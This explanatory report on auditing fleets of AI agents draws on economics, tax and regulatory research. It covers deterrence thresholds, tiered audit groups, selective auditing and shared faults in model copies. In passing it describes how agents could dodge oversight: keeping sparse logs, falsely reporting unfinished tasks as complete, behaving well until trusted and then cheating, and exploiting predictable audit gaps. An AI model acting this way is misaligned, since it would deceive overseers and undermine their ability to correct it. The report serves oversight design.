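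Secrecy does not stop a firm from escaping detection by supplying less evidence, as Attrition did. An AI agent could lower its detection probability in the same way by keeping sparse records. Under Burnat and Davidson's minimum of 500 people, the first audit caught Attrition. A supervisor could similarly flag agents with incomplete logs, although this rule would also flag agents that had little to do.

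### The audit probability that deters

Suppose a violation gains an agent g, and the agent loses F if an audit flags it. If the supervisor audits the agent with probability p, the expected loss is p × d × F. Audits therefore deter the agent if:

p ≥ g / (dF)

With g = 1, F = 20 and d = 0.7, the threshold audit probability is 1/14, or 0.071. Spreading five audits evenly over 100 agents gives each agent a 0.05 probability of being audited. A violation then has an expected payoff of 1 − 0.05 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.3, so the audits deter nobody. If the supervisor instead draws the five from a fixed group of 70 agents, each agent in the group has an audit probability of 5/70, or 1/14. This deters those 70 but not the other 30, which are never audited.

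Concentration works because audits change an agent's choice only once they reach the threshold, and further audits of that agent add nothing. In general, B audits can deter up to BdF/g agents. With d = 0.9, five audits would deter 90 agents, and perfect audits would deter all 100. Raising F from 20 to 28.6 instead would also deter all 100.

False alarms raise the threshold if the supervisor penalises every flag. An agent that complies still loses F whenever an audit wrongly flags it, so complying reduces its expected penalty by only p(d − f)F. With f = 0.1, the threshold rises to 1/(0.6 × 20), or 0.083, and five audits deter 60 agents instead of 70. The supervisor can avoid this by confirming each flag before imposing a penalty, but that takes time from other audits.

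Each agent must also know its own audit probability. If the agents know only that the supervisor audits five of 100 agents a day, they will all estimate their chance at 5% and none will comply. The supervisor therefore has to tell the 70 that they are in the group, which lets the other 30 work out that they are not.

When the agents in a fleet differ, the supervisor must choose which ones to deter. An agent that gains 5 from a violation must be audited with probability 0.36 to be deterred, as much as five ordinary agents combined. Deterring it is worthwhile only if its violations do at least five times as much damage as an ordinary agent's.

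### Why some agents go uninspected

Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, also find that leaving many agents uninspected can be best. In their model, a company or regulator pays several agents for work, and each agent decides how hard to work and whether to take a costly safety step. Skipping the step sometimes causes a disaster, in which case the agent receives no pay. An inspection reveals whether the agent took the step, and an agent found to have skipped it also receives no pay.

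The penalty is therefore the lost payment, so higher pay can replace inspections. Suppose the safety step costs the agent 1 and skipping it causes a disaster 2% of the time. For a given level of effort, an agent that earns 10 needs an inspection probability of at least 8.2%, and one that earns 20 needs at least 3.1%. An agent that earns 50 takes the step without any inspections, because a 2% risk of losing its pay is an expected loss of 1, which equals the cost of the step.

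Fallah and Jordan prove that when inspections become more expensive, the best contract has fewer inspections and higher pay. When the safety step becomes more expensive, pay also rises, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall.

When a fixed number of inspectors must cover many agents, treating identical agents equally can be a mistake. In one of Fallah and Jordan's examples, raising one agent's inspection probability by 0.10 is more than twice as valuable as raising it by 0.05, so giving one agent all the extra inspection is better than splitting it between two.

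In another case, the agents are identical except that half cost more to inspect. Once there are enough agents, the principal never inspects the expensive half. This result assumes that high enough pay can keep every agent safe without inspections. The uninspected agents stay safe because the principal pays them more. The 30 unaudited agents in the running example have no such pay to lose, so they break the rules.

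Fallah and Jordan observe that agents can gain by making themselves harder to inspect, since the principal then inspects them less and pays them more. A supervisor who skips AI agents because their logs take too long to read gives the agents' vendors a similar incentive. Requiring readable logs as a condition of use would remove it.

The paper also gives a method for assigning B inspectors so that each agent faces exactly its intended probability of inspection and no two inspectors visit the same agent. Each inspector covers a stretch of the list of agents whose probabilities add up to 1. If an agent falls on the boundary between two stretches, the second inspector may visit it only when the first has gone elsewhere. With 70 agents at 1/14 each, no agent falls on a boundary, so the supervisor divides them into five groups of 14 and draws one agent at random from each group every round.

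Keeping to a target audit probability is harder when audits depend on warning signs, because the number of warnings varies. Suppose monitoring software marks each of 100 agents as suspicious with probability 0.1 on a given day, and the supervisor wants to audit half of those marked. That takes five audits on average, but eight on a day with 16 warnings. *Efficient Committed Budget for Implementing Target Audit Probability for Many Inspectees* studies the smallest budget an auditor must set aside to meet such a target. Its proposed rule, bounded simple random sampling, needs no more budget than two rules adapted from the single-inspectee case. With enough inspectees, it comes close to the lowest budget possible.

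### Agents that choose what to claim

An agent can also cheat by making a false claim, such as reporting an unfinished task as complete. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* points out that if an agent earns any bonus for its unverified claims, it always does best by reporting success.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* analyses audits of such claims. Each agent has a true type, such as its level of assets, and reports a type that may be false. Higher reports earn higher payments. The principal sets an audit probability for each possible report, and an audited liar pays a penalty at least as large as the payment. In the model, audits are always accurate, and if several equilibria are possible, the agents settle on the one that is worst for the principal.

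An agent that lies receives, on average, the payment for its claim minus the audit probability times the penalty. This payoff is the same for every liar who makes the same claim, whatever their true type. Agents therefore lie if their honest payment is below the best payoff from lying, and tell the truth if it is above.

In the paper's two-type example, an honest low type receives 1, a high claim earns 2, and a false high claim caught by an audit incurs a penalty of 4. If a fraction p of high claims is audited, lying yields 2 − 4p on average, so auditing more than a quarter of them makes everyone honest. At exactly a quarter, low types are indifferent and in the worst case they all lie, giving the principal a payoff of 0.25. Just above a quarter, the payoff jumps to nearly 1.88. No audit rate is optimal, because the principal can improve on any rate above the threshold by moving slightly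 closer to it. A supervisor who has only estimates of g, d and F should stay well above the threshold, since a small shortfall can lose the whole benefit.

The paper proves that, under two assumptions, the principal gains nothing by looking at all the reports before deciding whom to audit. The first is that penalties rise no faster than payments in percentage terms, as with a fixed fine or a fine proportional to the payment. The second is that there are so many agents that one agent's report has no noticeable effect on the overall distribution.

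This is because agents respond only to the audit probabilities they end up facing. Any equilibrium under a policy that adapts to reports is also possible under some fixed set of probabilities. Adapting can only steer agents away from bad equilibria, and under the first assumption a well-chosen fixed policy already does that. In a fleet of 100, however, each agent accounts for 1% of the reports, so the second assumption holds only approximately. The paper leaves finite groups and audits that make mistakes as open problems.

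A fixed budget creates a different problem, because each false claim lowers the chance that any given claim is audited. Suppose ten of 100 agents can truthfully make the high claim and the supervisor has five audits. If only those ten make it, each faces a 50% chance of an audit, which is enough to make lying unprofitable, but if all 100 make it, the chance falls to 5% and lying becomes very profitable. The paper finds that when the budget is at or below a certain level, everyone making the highest claim is an equilibrium under every possible policy. That level is the number of agents, times the extra payment for the highest claim over the next one, divided by the penalty. In this example it is 25 audits.

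With a larger budget, the principal can prevent this outcome by promising to spend all the audits on agents who make the highest claim whenever too many of them make it. The allocation then depends on the reports, so a supervisor with a fixed budget needs to watch them.

Preventing every lie is not always worth the audits it takes. In the paper's simulations with three types of agent, letting everyone make the highest claim was sometimes best when most agents were entitled to it.

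### Several ways to cheat

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) adds an honest way for an agent to reach its goal. In its example, a loan applicant needs a higher score. Earning a credential costs 0.6, inflating reported income costs 0.3, and inflating reported assets costs 0.2. The penalty for getting caught is 2. If the lender audits 5% of each kind of claim, the expected penalty is 0.1, so inflating assets costs 0.3 in total and is the cheapest option. If the lender audits 40% of each, the expected penalty is 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

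The required audit rate depends on how much the agent saves by cheating, which here is 0.4 for assets and 0.3 for income. The lender therefore needs to audit at least 20% of asset claims and 15% of income claims. Making the honest route easier would lower both percentages. For example, if an AI agent skips tests to meet a deadline, extending the deadline might achieve as much as doubling the audits.

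An agent with several ways to cheat stops cheating only when audits make all of them unprofitable. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that choosing which of these ways to audit is NP-hard if agents' options overlap and the number of inspections is capped, so probably no fast method solves every large case. If each inspection instead has a price and there is no cap, a fast exact method exists. A supervisor with five audits a day faces the capped version, but it is still manageable when there are only a few ways to cheat.

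Agents may also differ in how much they lose when caught. A single audit rate then deters those with the most to lose. At the running example's rate of 5%, audits deter an agent with g = 1 only if F is at least 28.6. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti show that the best single rate usually leaves some agents undeterred, because deterring the last few requires too many audits. Some violations can therefore remain under a well-chosen policy. If the auditor also values catching agents that were not deterred, the best rate may be higher or lower.

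More auditing can also do harm. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that when audits sometimes accuse honest people, total welfare is highest at the lowest audit rate that deters cheating. They also find that a firm that bears none of the harm from false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, whereas a social planner prefers milder penalties and more audits. Both combinations deter equally well because agents respond only to the penalty multiplied by the audit rate.

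The supervisor rarely knows what agents gain from cheating and has to learn it from audits. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the total loss from this ignorance over T rounds grows in proportion to √T if each agent has one way to cheat and the gains from cheating vary smoothly across agents. If many agents gain exactly the same amount, the loss grows in proportion to T^(2/3). To halve the average loss per round, the supervisor needs four times as many rounds in the first case and eight times as many in the second.

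Copies of one model probably fall under the slower case, since they would all start or stop cheating at the same audit rate. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* also obtains a √T rate, for a principal who knows the payments and penalties but not how common each type of agent is. A supervisor of AI agents is most likely to lack information about those payments and penalties.

### Whether audits can deter AI agents

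All these results assume that agents weigh gains against losses, and whether they do depends on who is making the decision. Deterrence can work on people who misuse AI agents, because a vendor can lose a contract and an employee can lose a job. It can't work when the cause is a corrupted memory, which has nothing to gain or lose. The difficult case is an AI agent that misbehaves without a person directing it.

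The supervisor can restart such an agent, take away its permissions or give it less computing power, but none of these is automatically a penalty. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* sets three conditions for a real incentive: (1) the supervisor can set it and the agent can observe it before acting, (2) it depends on verified results, and (3) the agent's decisions take it into account. An unenforced warning in the prompt fails the first two conditions, and a threat to restart an agent that is indifferent to restarts fails the third.

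The paper tested two models on 60 tasks in 240 runs. Persuasive wording in the prompt had no detectable effect on success (p = 0.62). Changing the agent's resources raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This is weak evidence about deterrence, because more resources can improve results whether or not an agent cares about them, and the test measured success, not rule-breaking. In a separate simulation, the paper's full system cut the rate at which agents gamed their targets from 33% to 12%, but the simulated agents were designed to respond to incentives.

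Penalties could affect an AI agent through its reasoning or through its training. An agent might read about the audit policy, estimate its chance of getting caught and decide to comply. It would do so only if it had a goal that the penalty would obstruct, such as finishing a task for which it needs its permissions, and expected to keep operating. In the theory of *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, sustained effort depends on how much weight the agent gives to later rounds. A developer can influence that weight by preserving the agent's memory and identity. A persistent agent therefore has more to lose than a disposable one, and penalties that depend on its record can increase that potential loss.

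Training does not require the agent to reason this way. Agarwal and colleagues use "incentive" only to mean that the training signal makes a behaviour more likely. A penalty is then a low reward, which changes the model's weights so that similar behaviour becomes rarer. Audits of a deployed agent have this effect only if someone uses the results to train it or its successor. Flagging an agent whose weights never change may stop that agent, but it does not make the other 99 more careful.

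Agarwal and colleagues tested the training route by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small coding model. One copy wrote a program or declined to answer. The other either wrote a test intended to expose a bug or let the program pass. During training, a controller switched among eight tables of rewards and penalties according to the results. The main measure was the share of all answers that were wrong programs, which they call the hallucination rate.

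| Training method | Wrong programs at the end |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards, with an auditor | 28.6% |
| One fixed table of rewards, with an auditor | 59.8% |
| Fixed reward for correctness only, with an auditor | 60.8% |
| No auditor | 62.2% |

The rate before training was 61.9%, so an auditor with fixed rewards made almost no difference. The rate improved when the rewards kept changing, which is consistent with the theory that a fixed penalty also weakens the auditor's reason to audit. But the experiment does not rule out that the controller may have just found a better table of rewards.

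Part of the improvement also came from the model declining to answer. On 400 problems from a separate benchmark, the model trained with changing rewards produced wrong programs for 57%, compared with 84% for the model rewarded only for correctness. But the first model solved fewer problems overall, and it scored lower than the untrained model on Agarwal and colleagues' own measure of value. When they trained a model without an auditor and rewarded it for declining, it declined almost every problem. A supervisor who penalises agents for flagged work should therefore check that they are still doing their tasks.

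The study used one training run per method, on a task where running the code reveals most errors. It is evidence that penalties during training can change an AI model's behaviour, but not that a deployed agent will comply because it might be audited. Training on audit results may also favour violations that audits miss, because it penalises only those that audits flag.

### Random audits without deterrence

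Random audits can catch agents that break the rules even if they cannot deter them. If the supervisor audits five of 100 agents each round, an agent that breaks the rules every day has a 3.5% chance of being correctly flagged in each round. Over 20 rounds, its chance of being correctly flagged at least once is 51%.

Concentrating audits to improve deterrence reduces this detection, because a fault in one of the 30 unaudited agents would last indefinitely. The table compares three ways to use five audits a round, first for a fleet in which every agent weighs the odds and then for one in which agents drift at λ = 0.01 regardless of audits. As before, it assumes that every flag leads to a repair.

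| Audits each round | Agents that break the rules if all weigh the odds | Bad agents if none do |
|---|---|---|
| 5 drawn from all 100 | 100 | 22 |
| 5 drawn from a group of 70 | 30 | 42 |
| 4 drawn from a group of 56, 1 from the other 44 | 44 | 26 |

Concentrating every audit on 70 agents is the best policy if agents respond to audits and the worst if they don't. The mixed policy deters 56 agents and audits each of the others about once every 44 rounds. A supervisor who doesn't know whether agents respond can therefore use it to keep most of the deterrence, with only about four more bad agents than under equal auditing.

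## Choosing whom to audit from past results

An audit deters an agent more if its result also affects how often the supervisor audits that agent later. A flagged agent then faces more frequent audits in addition to the immediate penalty, and an agent with a clean result faces fewer. The economist Winston Harrington used this idea in 1988 to explain why many firms obey environmental rules even though inspections are rare and fines are small.

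### Light and heavy groups

Harrington's model divides firms into a light group, with few inspections and low fines, and a heavy group, with more inspections and higher fines. A firm caught breaking the rules in the light group moves to the heavy group. If an inspection finds a heavy-group firm complying, the firm has a chance of moving back.

Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students playing firms. The light group faced an inspection probability of 0.2 and a fine of 50, and the heavy group faced a probability of 0.5 and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 a round, and a heavy-group student who passed an inspection had a 90% chance of returning to the light group.

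A firm that considered only the current round would never comply in this version, because the expected fine in the heavy group is 150. But complying also brings the return to the light group closer. Friesen (2001), in *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations*, derives the highest cost at which a firm still complies in the heavy group:

highest cost = p₂F₂ + βup₂(p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) / (1 − β(1 − p₁))

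Here p₁ and F₁ are the inspection probability and fine in the light group, p₂ and F₂ are those in the heavy group, and u is the chance of moving back to the light group after passing an inspection. The discount factor β, the weight of the next round relative to this one, was 0.9 in the experiment. The formula gives a limit of 353, so a firm with a cost of 200 should comply. If u is 0.1 instead of 0.9, the limit drops to 173 and the same firm should not comply.

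The students responded less sharply than the model predicts. With a cost of 200 and u = 0.9, they complied 63% of the time in the heavy group and 11% in the light group, compared with the predicted 100% and 0%. Cason and Gangadharan also cite Helland's field study of American pulp and paper firms, in which a violation led to one or two quarters of more frequent inspections, as Harrington's model assumes.

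The prediction of 0% is the scheme's main weakness. A firm with a cost of 200 complies in the heavy group only so that it can return to the light group, where it breaks the rules again. Friesen shows that using two groups saves no inspections if the goal is for every firm to always comply, because the prospect of being moved to the heavy group does not deter a firm that would comply there anyway.

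Friesen's improved scheme moves firms into the heavy group at random, never inspects the light group, and releases a firm only after an inspection finds it complying. In the running example, five audits could deter a fixed group of 70 agents. With the same gains and penalties, and agents with a discount factor of 0.99, Friesen's scheme would keep about 80 complying at any time. This estimate ignores the time spent on second checks to confirm flags. A clean audit would move an agent to the light group for about four rounds on average. Every agent would be audited about once every 20 rounds, so the supervisor could also catch faults that no penalty deters.

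### What errors do to the groups

Errors weaken Harrington's scheme because they make an agent's group depend less on its behaviour. With a false-alarm probability of 0.1 and no misses, the highest cost at which a firm complies in Cason and Gangadharan's example falls from 353 to 317. Adding the running example's miss rate of 0.3 lowers it to 159, so a firm with a cost of 200 no longer complies in either group. Still, Harford (1991) finds in *Measurement error and state-dependent pollution control enforcement* that, even with measurement errors, a two-group scheme can have a lower social cost than treating all firms alike.

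False alarms do much more damage if agents cannot leave the heavily audited group. *Avoiding tax avoidance* (Greenberg, 1984) proposes a scheme with three groups: a small group with a moderate chance of an audit, a large group with a low chance, and a group that people never leave, which the tax authority audits every time. People caught cheating in the small group move to the large group, and those caught in the large group move to the permanent group. People who are audited in the large group and found honest return to the small group.

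People cheat in the small group but not in the large one, where getting caught would mean constant audits for life. In theory, Greenberg's scheme can reduce cheating to any level above zero on a fixed budget. Suppose a supervisor has 100 agents and five audits a round, audits are perfect, and getting caught merely cancels the gain from a violation. Ordinary random audits could then deter only the five agents that the supervisor audited every round. Greenberg's scheme could use the same five audits to keep ten agents in the small group, each with a 1 in 4 chance of an audit, and 90 in the large group, each with a 1 in 36 chance. Only the ten agents in the small group would break the rules.

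The agents have to be extremely patient for this to work. With these numbers, an agent must value a gain 300 rounds from now at least half as much as the same gain today. An agent that expects its owner to replace it within a few months has no reason to be this patient.

As Cason and Gangadharan point out, any false alarms in Greenberg's scheme eventually put everyone in the permanent group. With a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1, the 2.5 audits a round in the large group would move a good agent into the permanent group every four rounds on average. After 20 rounds, the permanent group would have about five agents, and auditing them would take the supervisor's whole budget. Requiring a second, independent flag would delay this to about 200 rounds but not prevent it. The supervisor therefore has to let agents out after enough clean results, even though this weakens the threat.

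Harrington's heavy group does not fill up in this way. If its agents are audited ten times as often as those in the light group, and one clean result is enough to leave, only about 1% of consistently good agents are in it at any time.

### Records on a fixed budget

A supervisor with five audits a day can still run out if many agents enter the heavy group at once. Liu and Neilson (2013), in *Enforcement Leverage with Fixed Inspection Capacity*, avoid this by ranking firms. The regulator inspects a fixed number of firms, and those with the highest emissions become more likely to be inspected in the future. Firms then also compete to avoid being among the worst. Ranking AI agents requires graded scores, because marking each audit only as flagged or clean produces too many ties.

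As with false claims, a fixed number of audits deters less when violations are common. *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (2021) studies this problem for a government that can audit only some taxpayers and can collect no more than the tax they owe. Taxpayers can avoid an audit by settling, so the government can concentrate on those who refuse. The paper examines divide-and-conquer strategies that encourage most people to settle. A supervisor could publish the order in which it will audit agents that have not reported their own mistakes. With five audits, the first five agents would expect to be audited and have a reason to report, which would free the audits for the next five.

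A confirmed flag should also lead to an audit of the agent's earlier work, provided that the agent cannot alter its logs. Cason and Gangadharan describe an experiment by Alm and colleagues in which people caught cheating on their taxes had either their later or their earlier returns audited. People complied less when the later returns were audited, because they could cheat until they were caught and then report honestly for the next two periods. A supervisor can audit past work by reading an agent's old logs, whereas a pollution inspector usually cannot measure last year's emissions.

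*Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) proves that a small number of audits can be enough when agents compete repeatedly for something they value. In each of T rounds, K agents report how much they value a single resource, such as a block of computing time, and a planner gives it to one of them. The planner can then audit the winner's report but cannot take the resource back or impose a fine. It can punish an agent only by giving it a smaller share of the resource in later rounds.

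The planner does not know in advance how often each agent would win by reporting honestly, and agents may exaggerate to distort the planner's estimate. Dai and colleagues' mechanism adjusts its audits as it learns and gives agents a reason to object when an estimate is biased. Its total loss compared with perfect allocation is at most of order K², however long the process runs, and it needs at most about K³ log T audits on average. No mechanism can reduce the loss below order K in every case. Any mechanism whose loss grows more slowly than √(T/log T) needs at least some constant number of audits, but this known minimum is far below the K³ log T bound for Dai and colleagues' mechanism.

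The limit on the number of audits grows very slowly over time but quickly with the number of agents. Going from 1,000 rounds to a million only doubles log T. If the constant in the formula is 1, the limit averages less than one audit a round after about 850 rounds for five agents, and after about 17 million rounds for 100 agents. So the result is more relevant to a few agents that share a resource than to a large fleet.

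### Whether a clean record earns fewer audits

Agents with good records seem to need fewer audits, which would leave more for the rest of the fleet. Suppose half the agents never turn bad and the other half have a drift rate of 0.01. After 12 audits each, or about a year of round-robin, 28% of the stable agents and 3% of the drifting ones have no flags. A year without flags raises the probability that an agent is stable from 50% to 91%. However, the other 72% of stable agents have had at least one false alarm, so the supervisor should confirm flags before counting them against an agent.

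An agent's past audit results are relevant only if it hasn't changed substantially since those audits. A developer may replace its model, or its owner may rewrite its instructions or give it a different task. Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) warn in *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* that estimates of an AI system's reliability may not carry over to new prompts, models or sets of tasks. Suppose five clean audits have lowered the estimated probability that an agent is bad to 0.0002. If an update has a 5% chance of turning a good agent bad, that probability rises to about 0.05. The supervisor should therefore treat an agent as new after a major change.

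An agent that behaves well only until the supervisor trusts it passes its early audits as often as a good agent, so a clean record also can't distinguish the two. Harrington's model predicts that some firms will behave this way, complying while they are in the heavily audited group and cheating in the lightly audited one. If a trusted agent's chance of a random audit falls from 1 in 20 to 1 in 60 per round, the average detection delay rises from 29 rounds to 86.

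Trusted agents often receive more permissions as well as fewer audits. More permissions increase h, the damage an agent does per round if it is bad, which is a reason to audit it more often. The index for drifting agents is about hλn²/2, where λ is the estimated drift rate and n is the number of rounds since the last audit. If a good record justifies dividing λ by four but the new permissions multiply h by four, the time between audits should stay the same.

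Finally, clean results mean little if the audits could not have detected the fault. In the earlier example, where audits could not reveal 20% of faults, nearly all the bad agents that pass five audits have one of those faults. Repeating the same audit less often on agents that have passed five therefore hardly reduces the supervisor's chance of finding faults they already have, but finding the remaining faults requires a different kind of audit.

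A good record can therefore justify longer gaps between audits, but only for the same version of an agent doing the same work. The supervisor should also keep some chance of an unannounced audit of a trusted agent, and that audit should cover the agent's work since it became trusted.

### Estimating how many agents are bad

Using past results to choose which agents to audit creates selection bias. The share of audits that find faults overstates how much of the fleet is bad, and it can rise simply because the supervisor has become better at picking out faulty agents.

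Random audits avoid this bias. If a fraction q of the fleet is bad, the probability that 60 audits of randomly chosen agents find no confirmed faults is (1 − 0.7q)^60. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 0.07, so after such a result the supervisor can say with 95% confidence that at most about 7% of the fleet is bad. Lowering this limit to 1% would take about 430 random audits without a confirmed fault.

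Confirming the flags is essential because 60 audits produce six false alarms on average even if every agent is good. The supervisor could instead subtract the expected false alarms and estimate the share of bad agents as (flag rate − f)/(d − f). Nine flags in 60 audits would suggest that 8% are bad, with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. Confirmation can also miss faults. If it takes a second, independent audit with d = 0.7, a bad agent is confirmed only 49% of the time, and the limit on the share of bad agents after 60 audits without a confirmed fault rises from 7% to 10%.

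The supervisor can reserve a share of the budget for random audits, which also reach agents with good records, and use the rest on suspicious agents. One random audit a round adds up to 250 in a working year. If none finds a confirmed fault, at most about 1.7% of the fleet was bad on average over the year.

Targeted audits can also contribute to the estimate if the supervisor records each agent's probability of being chosen. Suppose the supervisor audits three of ten suspicious agents and two of the other 90 in each round, choosing at random within each group. Over 100 rounds, the audits confirm 63 faults in the suspicious group and 4 in the other. Dividing the 67 faults by 500 audits and then by d suggests that 19% of the fleet is bad.

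Weighting each fault by the inverse of the audit probability, known as the Horvitz–Thompson method, corrects this figure. Each suspicious agent had a 3 in 10 chance of an audit, so each fault found among them counts as 3.3. Each fault found in the larger group counts as 45. The weighted total is 390 over 100 rounds, or 3.9 a round, and dividing by d gives an estimate of 5.6 bad agents. The method works only if every agent has some chance of an audit, and small chances make the estimate noisy. One more fault in the larger group would raise this estimate by 0.6.

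A supervisor can also assign more of the random audits to the groups where results vary most. Ye and colleagues tested a method that learns where human checks are most useful while the checking is under way. It needed up to 22.7% fewer checks than spreading them evenly in a simulation, but only up to 4.5% fewer in a real survey with 68 questions. If random audits are only a small share of the total, spreading them evenly is therefore a reasonable start.

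### Guarantees while auditing continues

*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) uses random checks to control the share of AI errors that escape review. An AI system gives each decision a confidence score. A human reviews every decision that scores below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with a small probability γ. Finding an error in a spot check raises the threshold, and finding one among the decisions below the threshold lowers it slightly.

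The size of each adjustment depends on the audit probability. With γ = 0.05, each error found in a spot check represents 20 errors. If the goal is for 10% of errors to escape review, one such error raises the threshold by as much as 170 errors found below it would lower it. The difference between the actual share of escaped errors and the target is then at most:

(1/η + 1/γ) / n

where η sets the size of the adjustments and n is the expected total number of errors. Gibbs and colleagues prove this without any assumptions about the data, so it holds even if the AI system changes or adapts to the audits.

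The guarantee is weak when errors are rare. With γ = 0.05 and η = 0.01, it takes 1,200 errors to guarantee that the share is within 10 percentage points of the target. The method also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. It does not limit the number of reviews per day, so a supervisor with five audits might not be able to keep up when the threshold rises.

A supervisor who checks results as they arrive also needs a test that stays valid whenever the auditing stops. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses e-processes, which work like the money an auditor holds after starting with 1 and betting repeatedly against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the auditor cannot expect to make a profit, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. An auditor who reaches 20 can therefore reject the hypothesis.

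For example, a supervisor might test whether at most 5% of the fleet is bad by betting that 15% is. Each random audit that finds a confirmed fault triples the score, and every other random audit multiplies it by 0.93. Five faults in the first 38 audits are enough to reject the 5% figure, as are three in the first six. If 15% of the fleet is bad, rejection takes about 60 audits on average.

In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the auditor could choose cases based on earlier results and sometimes reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. The tests are designed to find any sizeable group of cases in which an AI system performs badly. They cannot be used to estimate its average performance, because the auditor looks for difficult cases. Passing shows only that this auditor's strategy did not find a serious weakness. That is evidence that there are none only if the strategy would eventually find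 any that existed.

### Evidence from tax, workplace and factory inspections

Government programmes provide better evidence on targeting than any current study of AI agents. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses risk scores to choose most of its audits, but it also audits a random sample of about 15,000 tax returns a year to estimate unpaid tax. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used records of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to test whether one set of audits could both target risky returns and estimate unpaid tax.

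A simulation modeled 600 audits a year from a pool of more than 10,000 tax returns. Each policy for choosing returns used earlier audit results, which arrived after a one-year delay, to predict how much tax an audit would recover. The greedy policy chose the returns with the highest predictions. Risk-weighted sampling gave those returns a higher chance of selection and used the selection probabilities to correct the estimate of unpaid tax.

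| Policy | Tax recovered | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that found almost nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Greedy with some random audits | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Risk-weighted sampling, best for revenue | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Risk-weighted sampling, less variable | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
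| Random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Targeting recovered more than three times as much tax as random selection. Making 10% of the audits random reduced the greedy policy's bias by more than half and lowered its revenue by about 5%, though that drop is small enough to be due to chance. Henderson and colleagues prefer risk-weighted sampling because public agencies often need estimates that are unbiased by design. But risk-weighted sampling had a typical error of 25–31%, counting both bias and random variation, compared with about 10% for the greedy policy with some random audits. A supervisor who has no legal duty to avoid bias may prefer the smaller error.

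In the running example, using 10% of the budget for random audits allows one every two rounds, or 125 a year. If none of these finds a confirmed fault, at most 3.4% of the fleet was bad on average. Combining random audits with targeted ones, as the greedy policy did, requires a good predictive model. Henderson and colleagues' model used 500 pieces of information from each tax return, and few supervisors will have comparable data about their agents.

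They also tested a policy that gave tax returns a higher audit priority when predictions about them were more uncertain. It selected more people with high incomes but didn't recover more tax, probably because predictions for those people were less accurate. A supervisor who favors uncertain cases in this way could likewise use too many audits on agents whose work is merely hard to predict.

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, ran a programme that targeted dangerous workplaces and assigned some of the inspections at random. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) measured the harm prevented by inspections rather than the violations found. It found that each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years, a reduction of 9%.

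They then used machine learning to estimate what other targeting rules would have achieved. Inspecting the workplaces where an inspection would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as the rule actually used, and inspecting those with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well. This suggests that a supervisor can rank agents by expected damage without estimating how much each audit would help, unless some agents turn bad again soon after every repair.

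In the Indian state of Gujarat, extra random inspections had much less effect. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, a summary by the research centre J-PAL, describes a trial with 960 high-polluting plants. As usual, the regulator chose which of the 479 comparison plants to inspect. The other 481 received additional inspections, assigned at random, that brought them up to the legal minimum of about three a year.

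Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* that compliance rose only slightly, even though the extra inspections more than doubled the inspection rate. They attribute this to poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the dirtiest might receive ten. In their model of the regulator's decisions, inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted.

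OSHA's random inspections probably worked better because the agency had already narrowed the list to dangerous workplaces. This supports using warning signs, such as complaints and monitoring alerts, to direct most audits of AI agents, even if those signs are unreliable. But a single model update can make an AI agent's record obsolete, while a workplace changes slowly enough that its record stays useful for years.

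## Agents that share faults or work together

When agents run on the same model, pass work to one another or communicate, an audit of one can be evidence about dozens of others. But a reviewer who overlooks a fault in one agent may also overlook it in all the others. The policies described so far treat an audit as evidence about one agent only, which is wrong for a fleet of this kind.

### Faults that copies have in common

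Suppose an update to the model behind all 100 agents makes every one of them bad, and the supervisor audits five. If the audits err independently, all five miss the fault with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.002. But if the fault looks the same to the reviewer in every copy, the five audits either all catch it or all miss it, and the chance of missing it stays at 0.3.

Partly shared errors are nearly as bad. If the reviewer can never notice 20% of such faults, auditing five copies still misses at least 20% of them, as would auditing one agent five times.

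Shared errors also weaken estimates from random samples. The earlier limit of about 7% bad agents, after 60 random audits without a confirmed fault, holds only if errors in audits of different agents are independent. If the reviewer misses a shared fault in one copy, they will miss it in all 60, so the whole fleet could be bad.

When errors are independent, copies make the supervisor's work easier. Suppose the fleet includes 25 copies of one model, each with a 0.05 chance of being bad. Half of that chance comes from a possible fault shared by all 25, and half from faults in individual copies. A flag on one copy raises the probability that it is bad to 0.27, and the probability that any given one of the others is bad to 0.16. The probability of a shared fault is then 0.13. A second flag raises that probability to 0.49 if it is on a different copy, but only to 0.36 if it is on the same one.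 A supervisor who suspects a shared fault should therefore audit a different copy next.

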